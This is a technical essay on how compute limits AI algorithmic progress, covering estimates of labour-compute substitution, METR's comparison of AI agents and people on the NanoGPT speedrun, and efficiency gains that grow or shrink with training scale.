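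The fixed ratio also means that every company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments. If researchers and those experiments had to grow together, headcounts should have stayed flat, but they grew rapidly. Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make this estimate badly wrong. The Allen Institute's ratio did change, from about half of total compute going to development in its earlier, pretraining-focused work to 82% for Olmo 3.

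They see one argument against the first version, which is that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change $\sigma$ if that version were correct. But any error in the training data would also enter both sides of the second equation, and could change $\sigma$ even if the first version were correct. Neither estimate seems reliable enough to choose between the two versions.

When labour becomes abundant, small differences in $\sigma$ have a large effect on the speed of progress. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a value equivalent to $\sigma = 0.83$, at which even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on people and compute, the exact limit is $0.5^{-5} = 32$. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, the limit would be 2, and above 1 there would be no limit. Later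 models often leave open how much compute limits progress. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's result but explicitly excludes shortages of experiment compute from its analysis.

### What a fivefold cut in compute would do

In the online discussion of Josephson's post, one critic estimated that cutting compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with the same human researchers, and about 3.5 times slower if AI systems did all the research.

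The critic assumed that elasticities stay constant, which corresponds to $\sigma = 1$. Survey answers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, imply that the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.43. Cutting compute fivefold would therefore slow progress by a factor of $5^{0.43}$, or about 2.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so the same cut would leave a company with a fifth as many automated researchers. The survey answers imply an exponent of 0.32 for the number of researchers working in parallel. The combined slowdown is $5^{0.43+0.32}$, or 3.3, if the remaining AI researchers are as fast and capable as before. The critic rounded this up to 3.5, expecting that experiment compute would matter more once research is automated, and that a shortage of chips would in some cases make the AI researchers somewhat slower and perhaps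 less capable.

The estimate for human researchers depends on how easily people can compensate for missing chips, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With equal weights on researchers and compute, a fivefold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 1.8 if $\sigma$ is 2.58, 2.2 if it is 1, and 5 if it is zero. For a cut of this size, the difference between 2.58 and 1 matters little, but the loss is much larger at zero, where every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments.

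### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing data can't resolve such disagreements. They guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, and they use two thirds as the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. With that elasticity, a fivefold cut in compute would reduce research effort by a factor of 2.9, before allowing for diminishing returns to parallel work. However, a budget share is a guide only to the effects of small changes.

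One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much algorithmic progress each achieves. In company data, compute has grown alongside headcounts, pay and the size of frontier runs, so its effect is hard to isolate. Random budgets would separate it from those factors. To estimate $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, the experiment would also have to vary labour. For example, it could give some teams twice the staff and others twice the chips, then test whether extra staff help less when chips are scarce.

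They also propose testing how well methods from small runs work in large ones. If small runs are usually a good guide to large ones, a company can do a lot of research with little compute. Their third proposal is to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, as Patel and Han later did on a small scale.

Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that experiments will settle the matter. Testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Randomly assigning compute budgets would be more practical for small models, but the results might not apply to large ones.

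### People and AI agents on the same task

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a more limited comparison using the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. An earlier note from METR (2026) lists four recent records set by AI agents.

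METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it.

To estimate the cost of labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours of work and together reduced training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for other records to arrive at about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. It valued the work at \$150 an hour and rounded the cost of each 1% improvement to \$2,500. This excludes the cost of chips and much of the time people spent on background reading and discussion.

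Leaving out the cost of chips makes little difference here. The two contributors set 25 records in total, and each spent \$3,000 to \$4,000 on chips for all of their own. If every record took as long as the six METR asked about, their time was worth about \$90,000, more than ten times what they spent on chips. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

For the agents, by contrast, experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR ran six models for up to five days each, with a budget of up to \$10,000 for the model and its chips. METR thinks the high share was partly due to its set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to 32 chips, and they probably ran many wasteful tests. Compute's share of the cost was therefore low for people and high for agents on the same task, which is another reason not to treat a budget share as a measure of how much compute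 research needs.

### Where the agents' returns flatten

Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make small gains early on and then stopped improving. When METR repeated the measurements, those gains turned out to be noise, and both models had expenditure horizons of zero.

The newer models' results kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling added roughly the same amount, so going from \$4,000 to \$8,000 helped about as much as going from \$500 to \$1,000. Opus 4.8 finished with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of \$3,300, and GPT-5.5 finished with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of \$2,300. The contest's maintainer judged some of the changes too narrowly tuned to the exact loss target to be worth adopting.

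The horizons are sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people only \$1,000, the horizons fall to \$120 for Opus 4.8 and \$160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs \$10,000, they rise to \$14,400 and \$9,400. METR argues that the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar figures, though the ranking of these two reverses in the \$1,000 case.

People showed no comparable slowdown. As training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the time they needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same. In the research equation, that would mean $\beta$ was close to zero and ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and it had to estimate most of the hours people spent.

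### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first \$1,000, running it again may not produce the same gain. METR explains this with a model by Cunningham and Shetty that treats improvements as apples on a tree. Agents can find only some kinds of improvement, the apples on the low branches, which they gather cheaply but soon run out of. People gather those apples more slowly but can also reach the higher branches.

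The model implies that an agent's advantage depends on how much work agents have already done on the problem, because a second agent mostly finds branches that the first has stripped. Earlier human work should matter much less. If people pick evenly from the whole tree, for example, they leave the proportion of low apples unchanged.

This suggests that more chips wouldn't have helped the agents much. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would reach the same gains for less money but wouldn't raise the maximum much. The agents' choice of experiments is consistent with this. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to existing settings, while people more often changed the model's design or the software that ran it. Still, METR didn't run a controlled comparison giving the same agent different amounts of compute, so we can't tell whether a lack of ideas or a lack of chips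 limited the agents.

The benchmark is also unusually favourable to research with little compute. A complete training run takes less than two minutes, so checking an idea takes little compute even when the run is repeated many times to average out noise. Some results do carry over to larger models. The Muon optimiser came from this contest and is now widely used, although its advantage shrank with model size in Ma's tests. But METR notes that developers may not know how a pretraining method performs on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on training. The contest includes no test at that scale, so it can't show how much compute researchers need when a method's value changes with scale.

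## How an efficiency gain can grow with training scale

A new method's efficiency gain changes with scale if loss falls faster or slower with added compute than with the method it replaces. Given a scaling law for each method, we can calculate the gain at any amount of compute.

### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose the reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels out. To match the old method at compute $C$, the new method needs an amount $C'$ that satisfies

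$$b\,(C')^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

This gives $C' = (b/a)^{1/\beta}\,C^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the gain is

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute.

When the exponents differ, the two loss curves cross once, at some amount of compute $C^*$. The formula then simplifies to $f(C) = (C/C^*)^{1-\alpha/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is the larger exponent, the new method is worse than the old one below $C^*$ and better above it.

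As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 0.065 and $\beta$ be 0.1, so $1-\alpha/\beta$ is 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by $10^{0.35}$, or about 2.2. If the methods perform equally well at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain is 5 at $10^{20}$, 25 at $10^{22}$ and 126 at $10^{24}$. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the new method needs five times as much compute as the old one.

Small errors in the exponents can change the estimated gain a lot. If $\beta$ were 0.09 and the curves still crossed at $10^{18}$, the gain at $10^{24}$ would be 46 instead of 126.

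### Growth without new discoveries

In the example, if compute grows 4.1× a year, the historical rate for notable models, the gain grows by $4.1^{0.35}$, or about 1.6×, a year, even without any further discoveries. If compute grew only 1.5× a year, the gain would grow about 1.15× a year.

A researcher would therefore see efficiency improve steadily when comparing each year's models with the old method, but see no improvement when comparing them with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, in which the measured efficiency of successive Transformers grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to standard Transformers.

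The 1.6× figure is based on the old method's compute, which is what $C$ means in $f(C)$. Once companies have switched, the compute they record is for runs with the new method. In terms of the new method's compute, $C'$, the gain is $(C'/C^*)^{\beta/\alpha-1}$, and the exponent in the example becomes 0.54.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in the gain, if the compute is the old method's | If the compute is the new method's |
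|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| 1.5× | 1.15× | 1.24× |
| None | None | None |

Both columns describe the same two loss curves. An old-method run of $10^{22}$ FLOP reaches the same loss as a new-method run of $4 \times 10^{20}$, a gain of 25. A new-method run of $10^{22}$ FLOP matches an old-method run of $1.4 \times 10^{24}$, a gain of about 142. Effective compute is calculated from the compute a company used, so the last column applies to a company that has already switched to the new method.

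### Correcting a scaling recipe

A gain can also grow because the old method contains a mistake that gets worse with scale. The best-known example is a mistake in how compute was divided between model size and the amount of training text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times more compute train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. With each tenfold increase in compute, following Kaplan's recommendation therefore makes the model about another 1.7 times too large and the training text about another 1.7 times too short. A small error in the split between model size and text hardly affects the loss, but this error compounds as compute grows.

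Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost by assuming that the scaling law from the 2022 paper is correct. They worked out the loss that a model would reach with Kaplan's split, then the compute that the best split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is

$$M(C) = 1.85\times10^{-20}\; C \left(\frac{28738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.337}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

The first term in the brackets is the error due to the model's finite size, and the second is the error due to the dataset's. The second term falls much more slowly because Kaplan's rule adds little text as compute grows. By $10^{24}$ FLOP, it makes up about 90% of the reducible loss.

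| Training compute, divided by Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching to the best split |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ FLOP | 1.0× |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 1.2× |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 1.8× |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 3.4× |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 18× |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation at a much larger scale than in most of their experiments. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects.

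Gopher's developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule strictly, though. At Gopher's compute, the rule calls for a model with around 720 billion parameters, trained on only 115 billion tokens. According to the 2022 scaling law, Gopher's split required about four times as much compute as the best split, while following the rule strictly would have required about 13 times as much. The table therefore probably overstates what companies gained in practice. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that they don't know which recipe many developers used.

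The constants in their formula add some uncertainty. They come from one of three analyses by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the best model size grows as $C^{0.46}$. The other two gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50, which are closer to Kaplan's 0.73, so the penalty would probably grow a little more slowly under them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes a replication that traced the mismatch to fitting and rounding problems, and the paper's own analysis confirms Chinchilla's basic advice.

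Kaplan's mistake came partly from how his team ran and measured small models. They used one learning-rate schedule for every model, which Hoffmann and colleagues argue made training on less text look worse than it was. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the discrepancy to leaving embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers) out of the count of model size. These parameters make up a large share of a small model, and that share shrinks as models grow, so leaving them out makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

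Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, also point to the compute used by the last layer, the tuning of the optimiser, and the length of the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Small distortions like these changed the estimated trend, but following it wasted a lot of compute only in much bigger runs.

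### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model chooses which of its sub-networks, called experts, process each token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. For the same training compute, the model can therefore store far more parameters than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Published estimates of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models over dense models include 2×, 7× and 20×. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from earlier comparisons as an upper limit, because mixture-of-experts models are hard to test at the tiny scale of their experiments. One of the earlier studies reported a larger gain but didn't compare models at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the gain grow with compute.

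Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They compared designs at compute budgets between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, tuning the settings for each budget. The efficiency gain was larger when each token used a smaller fraction of the experts, and grew with compute. Their fitted equation predicts a gain of more than 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts.

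To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same 1 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for the mixture-of-experts model and $4 \times 10^{22}$ for the dense one. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the average test scores were 45.5 for the mixture-of-experts model and 44.0 for the dense one. This is good evidence for a gain of about 7× near $10^{22}$ FLOP, but a single pair of models can't show whether the gain keeps growing at larger scales.

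Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) report the 20× gain in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, for a training budget of only $10^{20}$ FLOP. They trained more than 100 models of up to 3.7 billion parameters and project that the gain would exceed 40× beyond $10^{25}$ FLOP. Even the largest of these models had fewer than 100 million active parameters, so the projection extends to about five orders of magnitude more compute than their runs used.

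| Estimate | Gain | Compute | Basis | Growth per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2× | Various | Earlier comparisons | Assumed to be none |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 7× | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Fits to smaller runs, then one pair of larger models | About 1.26× |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× | $10^{20}$ FLOP | Fits to small runs | About 1.15× |

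Adjusting for the difference in scale widens the gap between 7× and 20×, because at $10^{20}$ FLOP the equation from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of only about 4.5×. They attribute the gap partly to the fraction of experts that each token uses, which was one in 64 in the earlier study and one in 32 in their basic design. However, putting one in 64 into their equation raises the gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP only to about 5.5×.

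They also point out that the earlier study used the same hyperparameters in every experiment. If those settings suited mixture-of-experts models better than dense ones, the gain would look larger than it is. I think this is the more likely explanation, although nobody seems to have tested it directly. The two studies also define the size of an expert differently, which affects their conclusions about the best size.

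The evidence that the gain grows is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Under the gain function, a difference of only 6% between the exponents makes the gain grow by 1.15× for each tenfold increase in compute, and a difference of about 10% makes it grow by 1.26×. A small error in the fitted exponents could therefore account for much of the estimated growth. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged. In that case, the gain would stay about the same as compute grew.

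In an earlier study, from 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded instead that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, and their results implied that dense models would overtake at about 1 trillion parameters. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found that loss falls faster with parameters for dense models (an exponent of 0.126, compared with 0.115) but faster with text for mixture-of-experts models (0.147, compared with 0.127). Holding the text fixed while the models grow therefore favours dense models, whereas the advantage of mixture-of-experts models widens when the text grows too.

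All these figures count arithmetic operations. Mixture-of-experts models also need more memory and more communication between chips, so the saving in time or money is often smaller than the saving in compute. Splitting the experts more finely can widen that gap. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, the overhead of choosing experts outweighed the benefit of the finest split.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

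Some methods may work only once a model has reached a minimum level of ability. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, for example, rewards a model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct, so a model that never answers correctly gets no reward to learn from.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. If it succeeds on 10% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving a given problem at least once. If it succeeds on 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, and nearly all the compute goes to failed attempts. More pretraining can raise the success rate, so the same reinforcement learning might be almost useless for a small model and very valuable for a large one.

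The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites reports that small models don't learn a wide enough range of behaviours from this training, and that they stop improving at a much lower level than models with more pretraining. Its author found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute, and thinks the gain probably does grow with scale, but acknowledges that the evidence isn't conclusive.

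A single estimate of the gain also wouldn't show whether it grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional models to reasoning models is equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. We can't tell from that estimate whether the gain would be 2× for a smaller model or 50× for a larger one.

Measuring the trend would be hard. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and mid-training, so a researcher comparing large and small models would have to decide how to handle the data and settings at each earlier stage. Forethought also argues that much of the benefit probably comes from doing better on tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

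The minimum is a level of ability, which different models can reach with different amounts of compute. Better pretraining data or easier starting problems could bring a small model up to the necessary success rate. A method that worked only for very large models two years ago might therefore work for much smaller ones today, so it is risky to describe reinforcement learning with a fixed gain function like the one for two pretraining methods.

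### Gains that shrink with scale

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the gain falls as compute grows. The Muon optimiser's shrinking advantage over AdamW in Ma's tests may be an example. If a power law fitted to the results for the smallest and largest models held, Muon would fall behind AdamW at about 3 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with Muon's wide use. The gain may level off instead, so two model sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

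Data filtering is a more striking case, because the best choice at small scale eventually becomes the worst. Developers usually remove most of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before training a model on it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered sample of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions that kept 2.1% to 50.4% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed.

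The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute. The change required both a larger model and longer training. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

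The limited supply of text explains much of this. A filter improves a small run by directing its compute to the most useful pages. A long run repeats those pages many times, with less benefit each time, while the pages the filter removed may still contain something new. As scale grows, the filter's gain falls below 1, then reaches zero once training on the unfiltered text gives a loss that no amount of compute could achieve with the filtered text.

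Larger models also seem better at handling bad text. Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages to their sample after shuffling the words on each page. This made the smallest model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to appear together. Their mathematical explanation uses a simple linear model, which can learn several unrelated tasks without interference if it has enough capacity but must sacrifice some if it doesn't.

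Filtering stops helping only at scales far beyond current training runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on unfiltered text began to beat training on RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of the tokens, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. It took about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that a developer with an archive of 240 trillion tokens would need about $10^{30}$ FLOP before dropping this filter improved results. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so compute would have to grow 2,000-fold.

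That projection is very uncertain, because the full archive is 24,000 times as large as their biggest sample. Their experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data and all training after pretraining, any of which could move the crossing point. They expect filtering to remain useful whenever compute is scarce, which they estimate has been true of every training run so far. But the gain from filtering could shrink long before it disappears, as Patel and Han suspect, so a frontier run may benefit less from better data than the small runs did.

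## How much of past progress depended on scale

If a method's efficiency gain can grow with compute, some past progress may have come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues looked for inventions that could account for the 22,000× gain up to 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. They could explain a gain of less than 100× for small models, but 3,360× for the much larger training runs of 2023, mostly from two changes whose value grows with compute.

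### What small models gain

They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of SGD (stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler rule) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
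| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

The combined gains were much smaller than the product of these figures. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components at once to roughly their 2017 versions. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

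They explain the shortfall by analogy to a car. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Swapping a single component can therefore make that component look more valuable than it is.

They multiplied the 7.9× by rough figures from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The result is about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

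### The LSTM and the Transformer at increasing sizes

Next, they trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a power law to the best results above $10^{16}$ FLOP.

| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
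| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 helped about equally at every size tested. The LSTM's loss fell much more slowly with compute. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a similar difference in exponents for speech models.

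Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted lines to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's correction to that rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | About 2.6× | 12% |
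| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes depend on scale and together make up 88%. The 2.6× combines the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models with the 1.33× difference between the two Transformers.

In an earlier version of their paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 6,930×, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain depending on scale. The total has since halved but the share has barely changed, so the share is probably more reliable.

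### How much came from larger runs

The 88% is the share of progress that came from methods whose value depends on scale. It is not the share that larger runs caused, because developers would have got some of that value without training anything bigger.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. By 2023, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together gave an efficiency gain of about 1,300×. If the largest runs had stopped growing in 2017, developers would still have had the 77× gain. Growth in those runs after 2017 therefore contributed a further factor of very roughly 20, or a little over a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

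The share of past progress that depended on scale varies with the starting point. If runs had always been as small as the smallest ones in these experiments, the Transformer's advantage would have been less than 10×. From that starting point, larger runs account for a factor of around 200, or about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Either way, the gain required both the invention and the larger runs. A company that kept scaling up LSTMs would have had no efficiency gain, so it doesn't make sense to credit the whole 88% to compute.

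### Choosing a reference algorithm

Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of progress depend on which algorithm it is measured against. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, where compute grows 4.1× a year, the same Transformers improve about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to standard Transformers.

The rate depends on the baseline. The formula for the Chinchilla correction implies growth of about 45% a year between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP when the baseline is a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule. The 63% figure is approximate, because the exponents in the paper imply 48% if the LSTM's compute is what grows and 73% if the Transformer's is.

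All these rates are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute a company would waste by going back to 2016 methods. It doesn't show whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses this argument to explain away the popular estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months. He considers a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, he says, the method behind that estimate would count this as an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them after 2018.

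A commenter on his post doubted this. The 2024 study includes many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If later Transformers had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a statistical fit could in principle have detected it.

The exponents suggest that both are partly right. If a fit uses the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 for Transformers whose true exponent is 0.093, it underestimates the benefit of compute, and the rest of the improvement appears as algorithmic progress of 73% a year. With the Transformer's own exponent, this false progress disappears. A fit to both designs together would probably use an exponent in between and show some false progress, but less than 73% a year. It is hard to say how much because compute and time are closely correlated.

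### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the experiments took about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP to train, by the $6ND$ rule, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line from the experiments by nearly five orders of magnitude. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper heroic, and warned that gains might depend on scale at some scales but not at others.

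The LSTM estimate requires extrapolating even further. To match a 2023 Transformer, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or nearly $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so its power law has to hold over eight more orders of magnitude. No one has reported training an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860× if they kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they kept the power law's coefficient fixed instead.

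The second range is too pessimistic because it also changes the losses they measured. But even the first range includes both the 22,000× they were trying to explain and totals less than one-fortieth of that. So the experiments are compatible with the historical estimate but can't confirm it. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tried adding a second layer and using a common safeguard against overfitting, but each made the LSTM worse. They acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap or change the exponent. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam (the optimiser that AdamW modifies)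 for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

Other choices in the experiments probably make the Transformer's advantage look too small. All the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so the results leave out any benefit from handling long documents. Byrnes treats methods that make long passages practical as a separate kind of progress, very important but hard to quantify.

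The study also stops in 2023. Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen newer methods from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including finer-grained experts, the Muon optimiser and several kinds of reinforcement learning. One of the paper's authors replied that these were important but outside the paper's scope, which was to account for the historical estimate up to 2023. That's a fair defence, but it also means the 88% figure doesn't cover progress since 2023.

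Cunningham and colleagues accept the paper as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large runs. "Conclusive" seems too strong for experiments this small, although the difference in exponents is large and in the same direction as in the speech study.

### Differences between developers

Another weakness of the historical estimate is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this assumption can bias the result.

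If the developers with the best methods tend to have small budgets, their small models will perform almost as well as other companies' large ones. A statistical fit will then underestimate the effect of scale and overestimate how much of the improvement over time came from algorithms. If the best methods belong to the richest developers, the fit will overestimate the effect of scale and underestimate algorithmic progress.

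In these fits, the rate of progress is the yearly improvement in performance from better methods divided by the improvement from more training data. Whitfill suspects that the denominator in the historical fit, about 0.04, is far too small. He compares it with results from experiments that keep the methods the same, where this bias can't arise. As a first pass, he estimates that the historical fit overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

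The factor applies to the growth rate, so the correction is much larger than it sounds. Suppose a year of better methods lowers the loss by 0.09, and doubling the data also lowers it by 0.09, so the year's progress is worth one doubling. If the fit gives a reduction of only 0.01 per doubling, the same progress looks like nine doublings, or 512× instead of 2×.

Applying the correction to the 2024 study would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold. That is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found from an LSTM to a modern Transformer at tiny scale, so the full correction is probably too large.

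The bias might also go the other way. A commenter on Byrnes's post compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two families of models that other developers released in 2023. Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The richer developer seems to have had better methods or data. Byrnes suspects the data made the difference, since Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much material from books.

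Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid part of this problem by comparing models from the same family, which share a recipe. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then used the equation

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $F_m$ is its training compute. The slope $k$ is the benefit of more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

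The estimate of $k$, averaged over three generations of Meta's Llama models, was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which with this $k$ implies that the compute needed fell about 6-fold each year. Using the $k$ from each Llama generation separately gave yearly reductions from 4-fold to 20-fold, because a small change in $k$ has a large effect on the result.

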